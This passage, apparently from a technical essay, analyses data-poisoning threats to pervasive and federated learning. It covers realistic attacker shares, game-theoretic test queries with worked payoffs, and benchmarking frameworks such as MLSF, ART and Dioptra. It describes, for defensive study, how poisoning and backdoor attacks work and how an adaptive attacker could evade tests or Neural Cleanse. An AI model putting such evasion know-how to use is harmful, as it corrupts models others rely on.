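Experiments often assume that an attacker controls 20% or more of the devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that this is unrealistic for large systems. Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Someone able to do this could make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

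They proposed much lower limits. An attacker who can change only the training data might control 0.1% of devices, and one who can break into phones and alter the updates might control 0.01%. With these shares, attacks meant to cause general damage reduced accuracy by at most about one percentage point under norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with the plain mean, CIFAR-10 accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1% when the attacker changed data and to 82.9% when the attacker changed updates. (For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the paper's figures conflict. The introduction gives losses of two points for false data and ten for altered updates, but a later section gives five and two.)

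The claim that even the mean is safe is doubtful. The researchers scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so an attack that ruined the model late in training could look harmless. That score makes sense only if the operator can recognise the best version and keep it. They also say that one attacker with a large enough update can destroy the model as soon as the server selects that attacker's device. Their server selected at most 50 clients a round, so if 0.01% of devices are malicious, at most about 0.5% of rounds would include one. They say a production system may select up to 5,000 clients, which would raise that figure to about 39%. Their case for norm-bounding is much better, because that defence stops a single huge update from destroying the model. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, the strongest attack on norm-bounding lowered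 accuracy by less than five points.

Mouri and colleagues reply that malware can spread without anyone coordinating the infected phones. They cite Triada and Joker, which infected Android phones, and Stuxnet, which targeted industrial control systems. This answers the argument about the difficulty of coordination, but not the one about numbers, because they too say that a successful attack usually takes about 20% of clients, or 200,000 phones out of a million. Their examples show that malware can spread quietly, but not that it can reach a fifth of an app's users.

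Chen and colleagues take a position in between. They agree that most experiments exaggerate the danger, and they stress that random selection weakens an attacker. With 100 clients and ten selected each round, they calculate that an attacker would need to control 71 clients to have at least four selected 99% of the time. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five successive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance that one particular client is selected in all five. An attacker with ten of the 100 clients would have at least one selected in each of five successive rounds about 13% of the time. Their own range of 1–10% is ten to 1,000 times the limits that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed, and they give no count of infected devices to support it.

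The Japanese Gboard model described earlier could draw on 35.5 million phones. Buying 20% of that number would cost roughly $180 million, which hardly anyone would spend to make a keyboard worse. But the lowest limit, 0.01%, is only 3,550 phones, which a determined attacker could easily afford at roughly $90,000. That sum leaves out staff and the work of avoiding detection, which may cost more than the phones.

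Sensors in public places may be easier to take over than phones. *PCDM* (2026) points out that attackers can physically capture wireless devices as well as subvert their software. If a city had 50 air-quality sensors on lamp posts, an attacker who captured ten would control 20% of the network. Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits do not apply to such a network, because they concern phone-scale systems with at least 1,000 clients.

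Their limits also apply only to attacks meant to cause general damage. An attacker with a narrow goal may need far fewer devices. F-Secure found that ten computers out of 3,149 could change the model's output for a rare event. For a keyboard that a billion people use, norm-bounding and good device checks are probably enough to keep general accuracy high. An operator whose model has to recognise rare events should instead count how many honest devices report each one, because an attacker has to match that number.

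## Deterring attackers with test queries

Comparing devices with one another cannot expose attackers who supply most of the reports on a rare event. But an operator who already knows the answer to a question can expose a lying device from one false answer. Lagesse and colleagues based their 2016 defence on such test queries, which it mixes with ordinary requests for data so that a lying source cannot be sure whether the system can check its answer.

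The operator of the walking app could ask contributors to label short recordings, some of which a physiotherapist has already labelled. A city could request a reading from a roadside thermometer while an inspector takes one beside it with a calibrated instrument. Crowdsourcing companies similarly hide questions with known answers in paid labelling work.

Lagesse and colleagues expected test queries to catch careless attackers and to make careful ones attack less often. They suggested using the queries alongside other defences.

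### From mobile networks to training data

The idea comes from peer-to-peer networks, in which devices exchange files or information directly, without a central server. Lagesse and Kumar's *A Novel Utility and Game-Theoretic Based Security Mechanism for Mobile P2P Systems* (2008) considers a device that enters an unfamiliar peer-to-peer network, as a phone might when its owner arrives in a new place. Their workshop slides, *Game Theoretic and Utility-Based Security in MP2P* (2008), use the example of two conflicting sets of directions.

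The usual defence was a reputation system, in which a device asks others about their dealings with a peer before trusting it. It might learn that 20 out of 25 went well. According to the slides, this often works against a few attackers but fails when most peers are malicious, and it is vulnerable to peers that attack only once. Lagesse, Kumar and Wright (2008), in *AREX*, add that reputation systems need a lot of messages. The messages drain batteries, and dropped connections or malicious peers can stop them from arriving.

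In Lagesse and Kumar's alternative, resource exploration, a device makes a certain percentage of its requests purely to test the other peer, and blacklists any peer that responds maliciously. The device therefore does not depend on anyone else's opinion. Exploration requires extra requests but reduces the harm from attacks. In one comparison, they set the ordinary costs of taking part at 1 and the benefit of an attack at 100. The attacker attacked every time against an unprotected device, and 62% of the time against one that used exploration. A device that received bad responses to 62% of its requests would still be in serious trouble.

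AREX made the exploration strategy adaptive. Lagesse and colleagues wrote in 2016 that AREX had effectively discouraged attackers from supplying corrupted resources and helped users avoid sources that did. This may not carry over to training data. A traveller who follows false directions ends up in the wrong place and knows something went wrong, but a walking app that trains on a false label gets no such signal. The app therefore depends much more on its tests.

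### Deriving the equilibrium

The 2016 paper uses four quantities:

- Bmal is what the attacker gains when the system trains on a false answer.
- Cdisc is what the attacker loses if the system detects the lie.
- Bben is what the operator gains from a good training example.
- Cvic is what the operator loses by training on a false one.

Suppose Bmal = 2, Cdisc = 6, Bben = 1 and Cvic = 9. For each query, the operator chooses whether to send a test, and the attacker, who doesn't know whether it is a test, chooses whether to lie. A test yields no training data because the operator already has the answer.

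| | Attacker tells the truth | Attacker lies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary query | Operator +1, attacker 0 | Operator −9, attacker +2 |
| Test query | Operator 0, attacker 0 | Operator 0, attacker −6 |

Game theorists call this kind of contest an inspection game. If the operator never tests, the attacker should always lie. If the attacker always lies, the operator should always test, but then the attacker should tell the truth, and the operator no longer has a reason to test. The only stable outcome is for both to choose at random, with the right probabilities. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

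Each side is willing to choose at random only if its two options pay equally well. Telling the truth earns the attacker nothing. If the operator tests a share q of the time, the attacker is therefore indifferent when

(1 − q)Bmal − qCdisc = 0, or q = Bmal/(Bmal + Cdisc).

Here q is 2/8, or 25%. At this rate, an attacker gets an average of three false answers into the training data for every lie a test catches. The attacker gains 2 from each of those three answers and loses 6 from the lie that is caught, so the gains and the loss cancel out.

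A test earns the operator nothing either. If the attacker lies a share p of the time, the operator is indifferent when

(1 − p)Bben − pCvic = 0, or p = Bben/(Bben + Cvic).

This gives an attack rate of 1/10, or 10%.

The 2016 paper reverses these two formulas. In its text, p is the attack rate and q is the test query rate, but its equations are p = Bmal/(Cdisc + Bmal) and q = Bben/(Cvic + Bben). With these equations, the attacker in the example would lie 25% of the time and the operator would test 10% of the time. That cannot be an equilibrium. With so few tests, each lie would earn an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, so the attacker would always lie. The symbols may have been swapped, because p is the share of exploratory requests in Lagesse and Kumar's slides, which fits the first equation.

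### What changes the two rates

A heavier penalty reduces the amount of testing needed but does not change the equilibrium attack rate. If Cdisc doubles to 12, the test rate falls from 25% to 2/14, or about 14%, while the attack rate stays at 10%. The heavier penalty would discourage lying if the operator kept testing 25% of the time. But once the attacker stops lying, tests only waste queries, so the operator tests less until lying is worthwhile again. The equilibrium attack rate is the rate at which the operator is indifferent between testing and not testing, and the attacker's penalty does not affect it.

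For the same reason, combining test queries with a filter can increase the number of attacks. Suppose a filter halves the harm from a false answer, so that Cvic is 4.5. The operator has less reason to test, and the equilibrium attack rate rises from 10% to about 18%. The average harm per ordinary query still falls slightly, from 0.9 to 0.82. If the filter also halves the attacker's gain, the test rate needed drops to 1/7, or about 14%.

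Tests that miss some lies have to be more frequent. If a test catches a share d of lies and the others have no effect, the attacker is indifferent at

q = Bmal/(Bmal + dCdisc).

When d is one half, the operator has to test 40% of the time. The formula also covers an attacker who recognises some tests and answers those truthfully. If the attacker recognises nine out of ten, d is 0.1 and the operator has to test 77% of the time. If the attacker recognises all of them, no test rate below 100% is enough.

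Lagesse and colleagues mention the costs of sending requests and obtaining correct answers, but these costs do not appear separately in their two equations. Nor does the benefit of catching an attacker, which can be large if the system then stops using that source. If each test costs k and catching a liar is worth D, the attack rate becomes

p = (Bben + k)/(Bben + Cvic + D).

With k = 0.5 and D = 0, the rate rises from 10% to 15%. If catching a liar is worth 5, the rate returns to 10%. When tests cost something and catching a liar is worth nothing, an operator who can stop querying the source would do better to stop than to test.

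### Why a promise to test is worth more

In the basic example, the operator gains nothing on average from querying this source at the Nash equilibrium. The benefit of the good answers exactly offsets the harm from the false ones, so the operator could just as well ignore the source. The operator does much better by committing in advance to a test rate slightly above 25%. At 26%, the attacker loses an average of 0.08 per lie, so a rational attacker stops lying. The table compares the average results of 100 queries, assuming the operator keeps using the source even after it has lied.

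| Operator's policy | Attacker's response | Good examples | False examples | Operator's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never test | Always lie | 0 | 100 | −900 |
| Nash equilibrium, 25% tests | Lie 10% of the time | 67.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Commit to 26% tests | Never lie | 74 | 0 | +74 |

In a Stackelberg game, one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. According to Lagesse and colleagues, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton used one in 2011 to model the contest between an attacker and a classifier's designer, and used the solution to choose the classifier's features. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer did a similar analysis in 2012 with a Nash game, in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. A Stackelberg model is suitable when attackers can study the released classifier before they act, and a Nash model is more suitable when they cannot.

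Both groups analysed an existing contest, whereas test queries give the defender a new move. Lagesse and colleagues describe a system that adjusts its test rate so that the attacker adapts to it, which sounds like a Stackelberg leader. Yet they aim for the Nash equilibrium, where the defender gets none of the benefit of commitment in this example.

Commitment matters here because the two sides' payoffs are not exact opposites. The attacker gains 2 from a false answer and the operator loses 9, and both sides do better when the operator gets good data than when a test exposes a lie. *How to Pick Your Friends* (Tochner and Zohar, 2018) used a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, to study how peers should manage their lists of known peers and choose connections. In a two-player zero-sum game, committing to a random strategy gives the defender no advantage over the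 Nash equilibrium.

A commitment to test deters attackers only if they believe it, and they cannot easily measure the test rate when tests look like ordinary queries. The operator should therefore publish the rate but not the tests. It also has to keep testing after the attacks stop, even though the tests then seem pointless. This is easier if software selects tests automatically at a fixed rate than if someone with a budget to meet decides whether to test.

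### When most sources are honest

The equations describe a source that the operator knows to be malicious. In practice, the operator would stop using such a source, and the difficulty is that most sources are honest and nobody knows which ones are not. If a share m of sources always lie and the operator never tests, the average value of a query is

(1 − m) × 1 − m × 9 = 1 − 10m.

Testing everyone 26% of the time makes all the ordinary answers good, so each query is worth 0.74. Testing is therefore worthwhile only if more than 2.6% of sources are malicious, unless catching attackers has a further benefit. Below that level, it loses more good data than it protects.

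The exact figure depends on the invented payoffs, but the comparison helps show where test queries make sense. For a keyboard with tens of millions of users, perhaps 0.01% to 0.1% of devices are malicious, and testing every phone this often would be wasteful. A noise map with 12 contributors is a much better candidate, since even one dishonest contributor is more than 8% of the total. The result also depends heavily on Cvic, the loss from a false example. If Cvic were 999 instead of 9, as it might be for a medical alarm, testing would be worthwhile with only 0.026% of sources malicious.

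With few attackers, the Nash equilibrium offers no protection. If 5% of sources are malicious and always lie, an ordinary query is still worth 0.5 on average, while a test is worth nothing. An operator who decides query by query would therefore never test, and the attackers could go on lying. Under these conditions, the operator can deter them only by committing to test.

### Finding questions with known answers

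Lagesse and colleagues rely on "knowledge regarding ground truth", meaning correct answers, but do not explain where a pervasive system would get them. For temperature or air quality, an operator can place a few accurate instruments near ordinary sensors or drive one around the city. Checking a few readings from each sensor is enough to make submitting false readings risky, so the operator does not need correct answers for the whole city.

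Personal data are harder to check, because the user may be the only person who knows whether they were walking at 8.15 this morning. Asking them to label somebody else's recording does not show whether they label their own honestly, since a dishonest user can answer correctly for other people's recordings and still lie about their own. A second sensor that the operator trusts could provide the answer, but if every user had one, the app could take its labels from that sensor and would not need to ask users.

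Phones in pervasive systems often send readings on their own schedule, so the operator would have to add a way to request a particular reading before it could test the phones. In federated learning, the server does request model updates, but it cannot calculate the correct update because the phone's data are private. The server could send a phone data to train on and compare the result with its own. This would show whether the phone can train correctly, but not whether the user's own data are genuine.

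The tests also have to cover the questions an attacker might want to lie about. Suppose the operator has reliable labels only for brisk walks and for people standing still. An attacker who wants the app to fail for people with a gentle swing can answer every test truthfully and mislabel only the borderline recordings. Then d is zero in the formula for imperfect tests, however frequent the tests are. RONI has a similar weakness, but with test queries the operator can correct it one question at a time, for instance by asking a few people who walk with a stick to help make new tests.

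### Disguising the tests

An attacker who can tell which queries are tests will answer those honestly and lie on the rest. An unusual time of day, a slightly different message format or a recording that is cleaner than normal may be enough to reveal a test. An attacker watching the street can also see an inspector standing beside the thermometer. A hidden reference instrument that runs all the time is better, because the operator can decide afterwards which readings to check.

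Reusing tests is risky when contributors collude. If each ordinary recording goes to only one contributor but test recordings go to many, two colluders who receive the same recording know that it is a test. They can share it with the rest of their group, who will then answer it correctly. The operator can prevent this by sending some ordinary recordings to several contributors, which also lets the operator compare their answers. But every extra copy uses a query that could have collected new data.

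The attacker also learns from the system's reactions. If the operator blacklists a source immediately after it answers a test falsely, the attacker knows which query was the test. The operator can hide this by delaying the blacklisting for a random interval, but the system must keep the source's data out of training in the meantime. Lagesse and colleagues sensibly assume that the attacker knows the operator's strategy, but the attacker must still be unable to tell whether a particular query is a test.

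### Attackers with little to lose

Deterrence requires a penalty that the attacker cares about. Exclusion is a weak penalty in an open network because, as Tochner and Zohar point out, participants lack strong identities and can create false ones. If a blacklisted attacker can return under a new name at a cost of 0.1, then Cdisc is about 0.1 and the operator must test at a rate of 2/2.1, or about 95%. At that rate, the operator would collect almost no training data.

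Operators can make exclusion a stronger deterrent by putting newcomers on probation. If the system withholds a new source's answers from training until the source has passed several tests, an excluded attacker has to go through probation again before doing any more damage. Operators can also hold back part of a paid contributor's earnings and cancel that part after a failed test. Neither penalty does much to deter an attacker who has infected honest people's phones with malware, because the phone's owner loses the access and earnings, and the attacker still has many other infected phones.

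Tests cannot deter every attacker. A vandal may enjoy causing damage regardless of the consequences, and a well-funded group may accept any penalty for one successful attack. Tests can still catch these attackers. When the operator tests 25% of the time and excludes a source after its first detected lie, the chance of getting m false answers into the training data before exclusion is 0.75^m. That is 42% for three false answers and 5.6% for ten. For the 25 false walks that moved the toy app's boundary from 3 to 3.4, it is less than 0.1%.

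An attacker can largely defeat this protection by using many identities. If each of 34 phones lies once, about 25 of the false answers will get through on average. A system that keeps provenance records can remove the earlier contributions of every source that fails a test. This also makes lying less attractive to a rational attacker, because past successes no longer count after detection. However, it would not remove false answers from phones that escaped testing.

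The operator also has to estimate what the attacker stands to gain and lose. Lagesse and colleagues proposed estimating these values from how sources respond to tests. Eight years earlier, Lagesse and Kumar had warned that the game-theoretic approach "requires more knowledge than we will probably have". They considered setting limits on each side's gains and losses instead. This would show when it was rational to attack or take part in the network, but would offer no guarantees.

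Underestimating the attacker's gain is much worse than overestimating it. If Bmal is really 4 instead of 2, the operator needs a test rate above 40% to deter the attacker, who always lies at 26%. If the operator tests slightly more than 40% of the time when 26% would have been enough, they collect about 60 good examples per 100 queries instead of 74. An unsure operator should therefore test more often than their best estimate requires.

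Learning from one source's behaviour is slow. A source that lies 10% of the time will pass an average of nine tests before failing one. For a 95% chance of catching it, the operator needs 29 tests, or about 116 queries at a test rate of 25%. A source that escaped detection would by then have answered about 87 ordinary queries, roughly nine of them falsely. The system could learn faster by pooling results from many sources, but that works only if the attackers behave alike. Evidence of deterrence is also hard to get, because a simulated attacker with a fixed script keeps lying however often the system tests it.

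### When honest sources fail

Honest sources make mistakes, since people sometimes press the wrong button and working sensors occasionally produce bad readings. Lagesse and Kumar noted that benign peers may be unreliable. Suppose an honest source gives a wrong answer to 1% of tests and the operator excludes any source that fails once. Over 100 queries, 25 of them tests, the operator has about a 22% chance (1 − 0.99^25) of excluding this source. Allowing one failure reduces the chance to 2.6%, but it also lets an attacker lie without penalty until the first failure. At a 25% test rate, each identity would add an average of three false answers to the training data before that failure.

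Honest users are more likely to fail a test query after a real change if the expected answers are old. The user with the injured knee would fail a test that compared the swing of their walk with its usual swing before the injury. This would be worse than a filter rejecting the recordings, because the operator would treat an honest person as an attacker. If the operator excluded users who failed, the system would lose contributors just when it needed their data to adapt.

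Tests with up-to-date answers avoid this problem. The injured user could walk on a treadmill in a clinic. The phone would record a swing of 2.5, the user would label it "walking", and the moving belt would confirm the label. Such test queries can therefore help to tell an attack from a real change. Malware on the phone might still detect the clinic from its location and suspend the attack while there.

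Sensors need some tolerance as well. Without any tampering, a thermometer in the sun may read 2°C more than a reference instrument in the shade nearby. It would fail if the operator allowed a difference of only 1°C, but allowing 3°C lets an attacker add up to 3°C to an accurate reading, even on every query, without failing a test. The tolerance therefore limits the size of each false reading but does not deter a patient attacker from introducing a small, steady error. Putting the reference instrument right beside the thermometer would allow a smaller tolerance, although someone with a heater could then warm both.

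## Modular frameworks for testing defences

Lagesse and colleagues also planned a framework for testing their queries alongside other defences. Published results are a poor substitute for such tests because they come from experiments with different data, learners, attacks and amounts of poison. A spam filter with RONI recognised 95% of legitimate messages, a classifier with grouping by source was 73% accurate, and language models corrected 100% of false activity labels, but the defence with the highest figure is not necessarily the best.

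Attacks are just as hard to compare. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers had tested attacks under inconsistent conditions, even when the attacks had identical goals, and that results depended heavily on the test setup. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), their benchmark showed that many attacks were less effective than claimed when the victim used a different network design, method of adjusting the parameters or way of varying the training images. This was true even when the attacker knew the whole system.

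That finding also casts doubt on tests of defences. If an attack fails after a researcher moves it to a new setup and adds a defence, it might have failed there anyway. The researcher can only tell by running the same attack in the same setup without the defence. The size of the changes an attack is allowed to make also matters. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* notes that attacks described as clean-label often alter images so much that the damage is visible. Testing a defence only on those attacks is an easier test than using subtle changes.

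### The framework of 2016

In the Machine Learning Security Framework (MLSF), Lagesse and colleagues divided a simulated attack into five parts. This was meant to let a researcher replace one part while keeping everything else the same.

| Part | What it does | Example for the walking app |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Supplies the task, and determines which learners are suitable and how an attacker can interact with the training data | The app and its contributors |
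| Features | Extracts training data from the application and formats them for the learner | The strength of the swing in each window |
| Attack module | Poisons the data, using strategies that other tests can reuse | Labelling walks as "standing" |
| Mitigation technique | Defends the learner by intervening as the system acquires training data | RONI or test queries |
| Learning algorithm | Trains the model | The average swing for each label |

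The paper has a diagram of these parts but no code. One test run could look like this:

```
choose application, features, attack, defence, learner
fix the random seed
model = learner.train(features.extract(application.clean_data))
for each round:
    raw   = application.collect()
    raw   = attack.poison(raw, application.limits)
    data  = features.extract(raw)
    data  = defence.filter(data)
    model = learner.update(model, data)
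report the model's errors on clean test data
```

In the walking app, the application passes on labelled motion readings, and the attack changes some of the labels. The features part reduces each window to a swing, the defence drops any data it flags as suspicious, and the learner updates its two averages. To compare RONI with an outlier filter, the researcher changes one name in the first line. The random seed, which fixes the run's random choices, stays the same, so both defences receive the same clean data and the same poison.

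In this loop, the attack changes raw data, as malware on a phone or a lying contributor would. Biggio and colleagues' attack on support vector machines calculates damaging features directly, so it would have to come after the features step. Moving it there gives the attacker more power, so a fair comparison has to keep the attack's position fixed.

Some of the five parts are harder to exchange than others. Lagesse and colleagues acknowledged that the features part depends entirely on the application and that attack modules largely do too. Label flipping works on almost any classifier, but a false "oven on" command has no meaning in a walking app. Some attacks also depend on the learner. For example, the attack on support vector machines follows a gradient, which a random forest does not have.

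The framework has no separate part for the measure of success or for change in the environment, though a researcher would want to vary both. A year later, Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, examined how a targeted attack affects the usual measures of a model's performance, and proposed a new measure for detecting the attack while it is happening. Lagesse and colleagues criticised RONI mainly because it does not suit changing environments, but a researcher could use the framework to test this only by building a change into the application, such as users moving their phones to handbags.

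### Plans for a public site

Lagesse and colleagues planned to publish the source code and to build a website where other researchers could submit defences for assessment. Users would choose whether the data came from a file or a live sensor, and whether the test ran on a powerful remote computer or a mobile device. The team also intended to work out which applications each defence suited best.

Testing on real devices was a particularly good idea, because a defence can keep a model accurate and still be unusable. RONI's slow training, for example, might be acceptable on a server but not on a watch. The public site would have needed more care, because if it always ran the same attacks, researchers could tune their defences to them, and a high score would be weak evidence that a defence worked against new attacks.

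The team seems never to have released the framework. The University of Washington's *Refereed Publications*, a list of Lagesse's papers that runs to 2026, includes no paper after 2016 with the framework's name in its title, and the abstract of the 2017 study does not mention it. In 2024 Lagesse chaired the committee for a master's thesis that built another modular framework, and the thesis's bibliography does not include the 2016 paper. The group may have used a version privately or posted one without a paper. But the framework was meant for open comparison, which requires other researchers to be able to find the code.

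Tran's thesis, *LSTAR Framework* (2024), is about evasion. Its framework has eight parts: the network, dataset loaders, layers, activation functions, loss functions, metrics, optimisers and attacks. A researcher can therefore vary the inside of a neural network in much more detail than MLSF proposed, and can also change the measure of success. The framework has no separate part for defences, although the thesis describes them as built into the modules. It supports only multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, and Tran leaves time-series data to future work.

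Tran gives two reasons for building the framework. Experiments are hard for others to repeat when researchers write their own frameworks, and adding an existing library to their code can cause conflicts between software versions. Writing another framework avoids these conflicts but adds to the difficulty of repeating experiments.

### Counting the runs

Exchangeable parts make each test quick to set up, but the number of tests grows fast. Four attacks, five defences, three learners and three applications give

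4 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 180

combinations. Results vary with the random choice of training examples, so a researcher might repeat each combination ten times, which makes 1,800 runs.

Even that leaves out the necessary baselines. Runs without a defence show whether the attack works in this setup, and runs without an attack show how much honest data a defence throws away. Adding "no defence" and "no attack" as options gives 5 × 6 × 3 × 3 = 270 combinations, or 2,700 runs. Trying each attack with five different shares of poisoned data as well gives 21 attack settings, including "no attack", and 11,340 runs. At ten minutes each, one computer would need about 79 days. Repeating everything in a stable environment, a slowly drifting one and one that changes suddenly would triple that.

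*Motivation*, a page in the documentation for NIST's testing tool, calls this a "combinatorial explosion". BackdoorBench, a 2022 benchmark by Wu, Chen and colleagues for backdoor attacks on image classifiers, is an example. It began with eight attacks, nine defences, five shares of poisoned data, five networks and four datasets, which make 8,000 combinations if "no defence" is counted as a tenth defence option.

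An operator needs far fewer runs than a researcher who wants general conclusions. The walking app has one learner and one application, so four attacks and five defences, with both baselines, make 30 combinations. These need 300 runs, which would take just over two days at ten minutes each. The operator can leave out attacks that nobody could carry out on the app, but identifying them requires a realistic adversary model.

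### What later tools let users exchange

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a library of ready-made attacks and defences that researchers can call from their own programs. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI organisation. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page lists four threats: evasion, poisoning, stealing a model through queries, and extracting private facts about its training data. The project aims to support all popular machine-learning software and every type of data.

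IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* describes one of the toolbox's early defences against poisoning, which checks a trained neural network for backdoors. The defence records how the network's internal units respond to each training example and groups similar responses. The network may give a poisoned image with a trigger the same label as a clean one but for a different reason, so its responses to the two images can fall into separate groups. IBM reported good results against known backdoor attacks.

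A library such as the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) makes experiments easier to write, but it does not make them comparable. Two researchers can use the same ART attack with different datasets, neural networks and fractions of poisoned data, because the program that calls the library sets all three.

Dioptra, a testbed from the US standards institute NIST, organises the whole experiment. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described a design in which researchers can swap datasets, models, attacks and defences. NIST also lists evaluations among the parts that can be swapped, and includes poisoning among the attacks. It defines poisoning as altering the data "used to create or maintain a model". The word "maintain" covers retraining after release, the main concern for pervasive systems.

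A user describes an experiment in a text file that specifies the components and how they connect. According to NIST's *Architecture Overview*, Dioptra then places the job in a queue. A worker picks it up, runs the components and records the results. Each worker is a Docker container, which packages a program with all the other software it needs. This should prevent most of the version conflicts that Tran describes. According to NIST's *Dioptra* page, the tool also keeps a snapshot of everything an experiment used, so that someone else can repeat it.

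Dioptra also assigns a type to each component's inputs and outputs. A filter that produces a dataset, for example, can connect only to a component that accepts one. This catches incompatible components, but not all missing information. Two activity datasets can have the same type even if only one records which phone supplied each example, and a defence that groups data by source would work only on that one.

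Several other tools have a narrower purpose or a more fixed procedure. SecML, a Python library that Melis, Demontis and colleagues introduced in 2019, includes poisoning attacks on classical learners such as support vector machines. Armory, which Two Six Technologies developed for a US military research programme, runs standard scenarios from a configuration file and takes many of its attacks and defences from ART. Li, Ngai and colleagues built Blades for federated learning. It simulates clients and lets researchers change the attack and the server's rule for combining updates.

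| Tool | Parts that users can exchange | Poisoning | Data that arrive over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Models, attacks, defences | Yes | Users write the loop themselves |
| Dioptra | Datasets, models, attacks, defences, evaluations | Yes | Users write a component for it |
| SecML | Datasets, classifiers, attacks | Yes | Users write the loop themselves |
| Armory | Datasets, models, attacks, defences, metrics | Yes | Standard scenarios use fixed datasets |
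| BackdoorBench | Datasets, networks, attacks, defences, share of poison | Backdoors only | Fixed datasets |
| Blades | Datasets, models, attacks, combination rules | Yes | Many training rounds, but fixed data for each client |

The last column shows the largest gap for pervasive computing. Repeated rounds of federated learning do not simulate a changing environment if each simulated phone keeps its starting dataset. No user's walk changes, so the test cannot show whether a defence mistakes an injured user for an attacker. A researcher can write the missing loop that changes the data, but must choose when the drift starts, how fast it goes and whether the attack coincides with it. Researchers who make these choices separately will again get results that nobody can compare.

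Later tools resemble the planned website more than the planned tests on phones. Georgia Tech and Intel's *MLsploit*, demonstrated in 2019, is a cloud-based system for comparing attacks and defences. NIST suggests using Dioptra as a common platform for public evaluations, and SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* reports that Dioptra's web interface suits people with little programming experience. However, Dioptra's ready-made workers run standard machine-learning software in containers, so measuring a defence's effect on a watch's battery would take additional equipment and code.

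### Which tools are maintained

A benchmark loses its value if nobody adds new attacks or keeps it working with current software. In May 2026, Dioptra's package page offered version 1.1.0 "with on-going improvements and development" and described access controls for user accounts as "coming soon". Those controls would matter to anyone who wanted to run a public competition on Dioptra.

ART remains widely used, but its maintenance looks slower. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page recorded 27,716 downloads in a 30-day period in mid-2026, some of them by automated systems. The latest version at that point was 1.20.1, from July 2025. In May 2026, Red Hat's *Bug 2476638* recorded a serious security flaw in the part of ART that works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning jobs. The flaw lets an attacker run their own code through a doctored saved file. Two months later,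 the entry was still marked "new" and listed no corrected version. Red Hat tracks the flaw for its own customers, so a fix may exist elsewhere. Researchers who test other people's models should still be careful about opening the files.

### When a defence is not a separate part

In MLSF, a defence should "act independently of the rest of the framework" and deal only with the acquisition of training data. An outlier filter with a fixed trusted set meets this condition because it receives a batch of examples and returns a smaller one, whatever the learner does next.

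RONI, which Lagesse and colleagues give as an example of a modular defence, is not fully separate from the model. It retrains the model to test each example, so it needs access to the learner, as well as trusted data. ART's backdoor defence needs even more access, because it reads the responses of units inside a trained network. This dependence has caused errors in practice. The release notes for ART 1.17.0, reprinted on Safety CLI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox* page, list a fix to two poisoning defences that had not converted the network's responses into the right shape.

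These cases need only a wider interface, through which a defence could receive the learner, a trusted set and each example's provenance along with the data. Other defences do not fit the slot. Cinà and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before, during or after training, and each group needs different access.

Defences applied before training filter the data, so the operator must control the data. Someone who outsources the whole training process cannot use these defences.

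Defences that act during training change the learner. One method, first developed to protect privacy, limits the size of the gradient from each example so that no single example can move the model's parameters far. In MLSF it would have to be a new learning algorithm instead of a mitigation technique. The same is true of a longer memory and, in federated learning, of taking the median of the updates instead of the mean.

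After training, a defender can inspect the model. Cinà and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, which searches for a change that makes the model label pictures of dogs, for example, as "parrot". For a clean model, the search usually finds a change scattered across almost the whole picture. If a small patch is enough, the patch is probably a backdoor's trigger. The defender can then retrain the model on correctly labelled pictures that contain it. The method needs the model's parameters and a few clean examples, but not the training data that MLSF's defences are supposed to filter.

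Defences that change the learner can also reduce the number of possible combinations. If two of the five defences each work with only one of the three learners, each attack and application has 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11 possible pairs of defence and learner instead of 15, and the total falls from 180 combinations to 132. Averaging each defence's score over all its combinations would then be unfair, because some defences would have been tested only with a learner that might be unusually easy to protect. It is better to compare each modified learner with its own unmodified version.

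An average over attacks can also mislead. Cinà and colleagues say that a defence generally works against one kind of attack. Neural Cleanse would do badly on average in a test where three of the four attacks had no trigger, even if it stopped every backdoor. An operator worried about backdoors needs separate results for each attack.

Some ordinary precautions are hard to represent as modules. Cinà and colleagues recommend letting only trusted people change training data, logging who changed what, and varying the times and places of data collection so that an attacker is less likely to supply much of it. These measures change what the attacker can reach, so in the pseudocode they would alter the application's limits on the attack, which are supposed to be the same for every defence in the comparison.

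### When the attacker responds

Test queries fit MLSF's interface better than many filters do, because they are a way of acquiring data, but their score depends on the attack module. Suppose, with the invented payoffs from the previous section, that the operator tests 26% of the time and keeps using the source even after it has lied. If the module simulates an attacker who always lies, 74 false examples enter the training data over 100 queries, and the operator's total is −666. If it simulates an attacker who calculates the expected gain from lying, the attacker stops lying and the operator's total is +74. The defence, data and learner are the same in both runs, so a score for test queries can't be interpreted without a description of how the attacker makes decisions.

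The attack module would therefore need information about the operator's test rate and the consequences of the false data it sent earlier. Lagesse and colleagues assumed an attacker that learns in this way, for example by noticing that the system no longer requests its data. But in describing the framework, they say only that attack modules contain reusable strategies, not what information the modules receive.

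Adaptive attackers cause the same difficulty for filters and other defences. An attacker who knows about Neural Cleanse can add pictures that contain the trigger but have correct labels, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. Someone has to design this attack specifically for Neural Cleanse. A framework can store it and rerun it in seconds, but does not create a matching attack when a user swaps in a new defence. Cinà and colleagues found few adaptive attacks in the research on poisoning, and concluded that the limits of existing defences were poorly understood.

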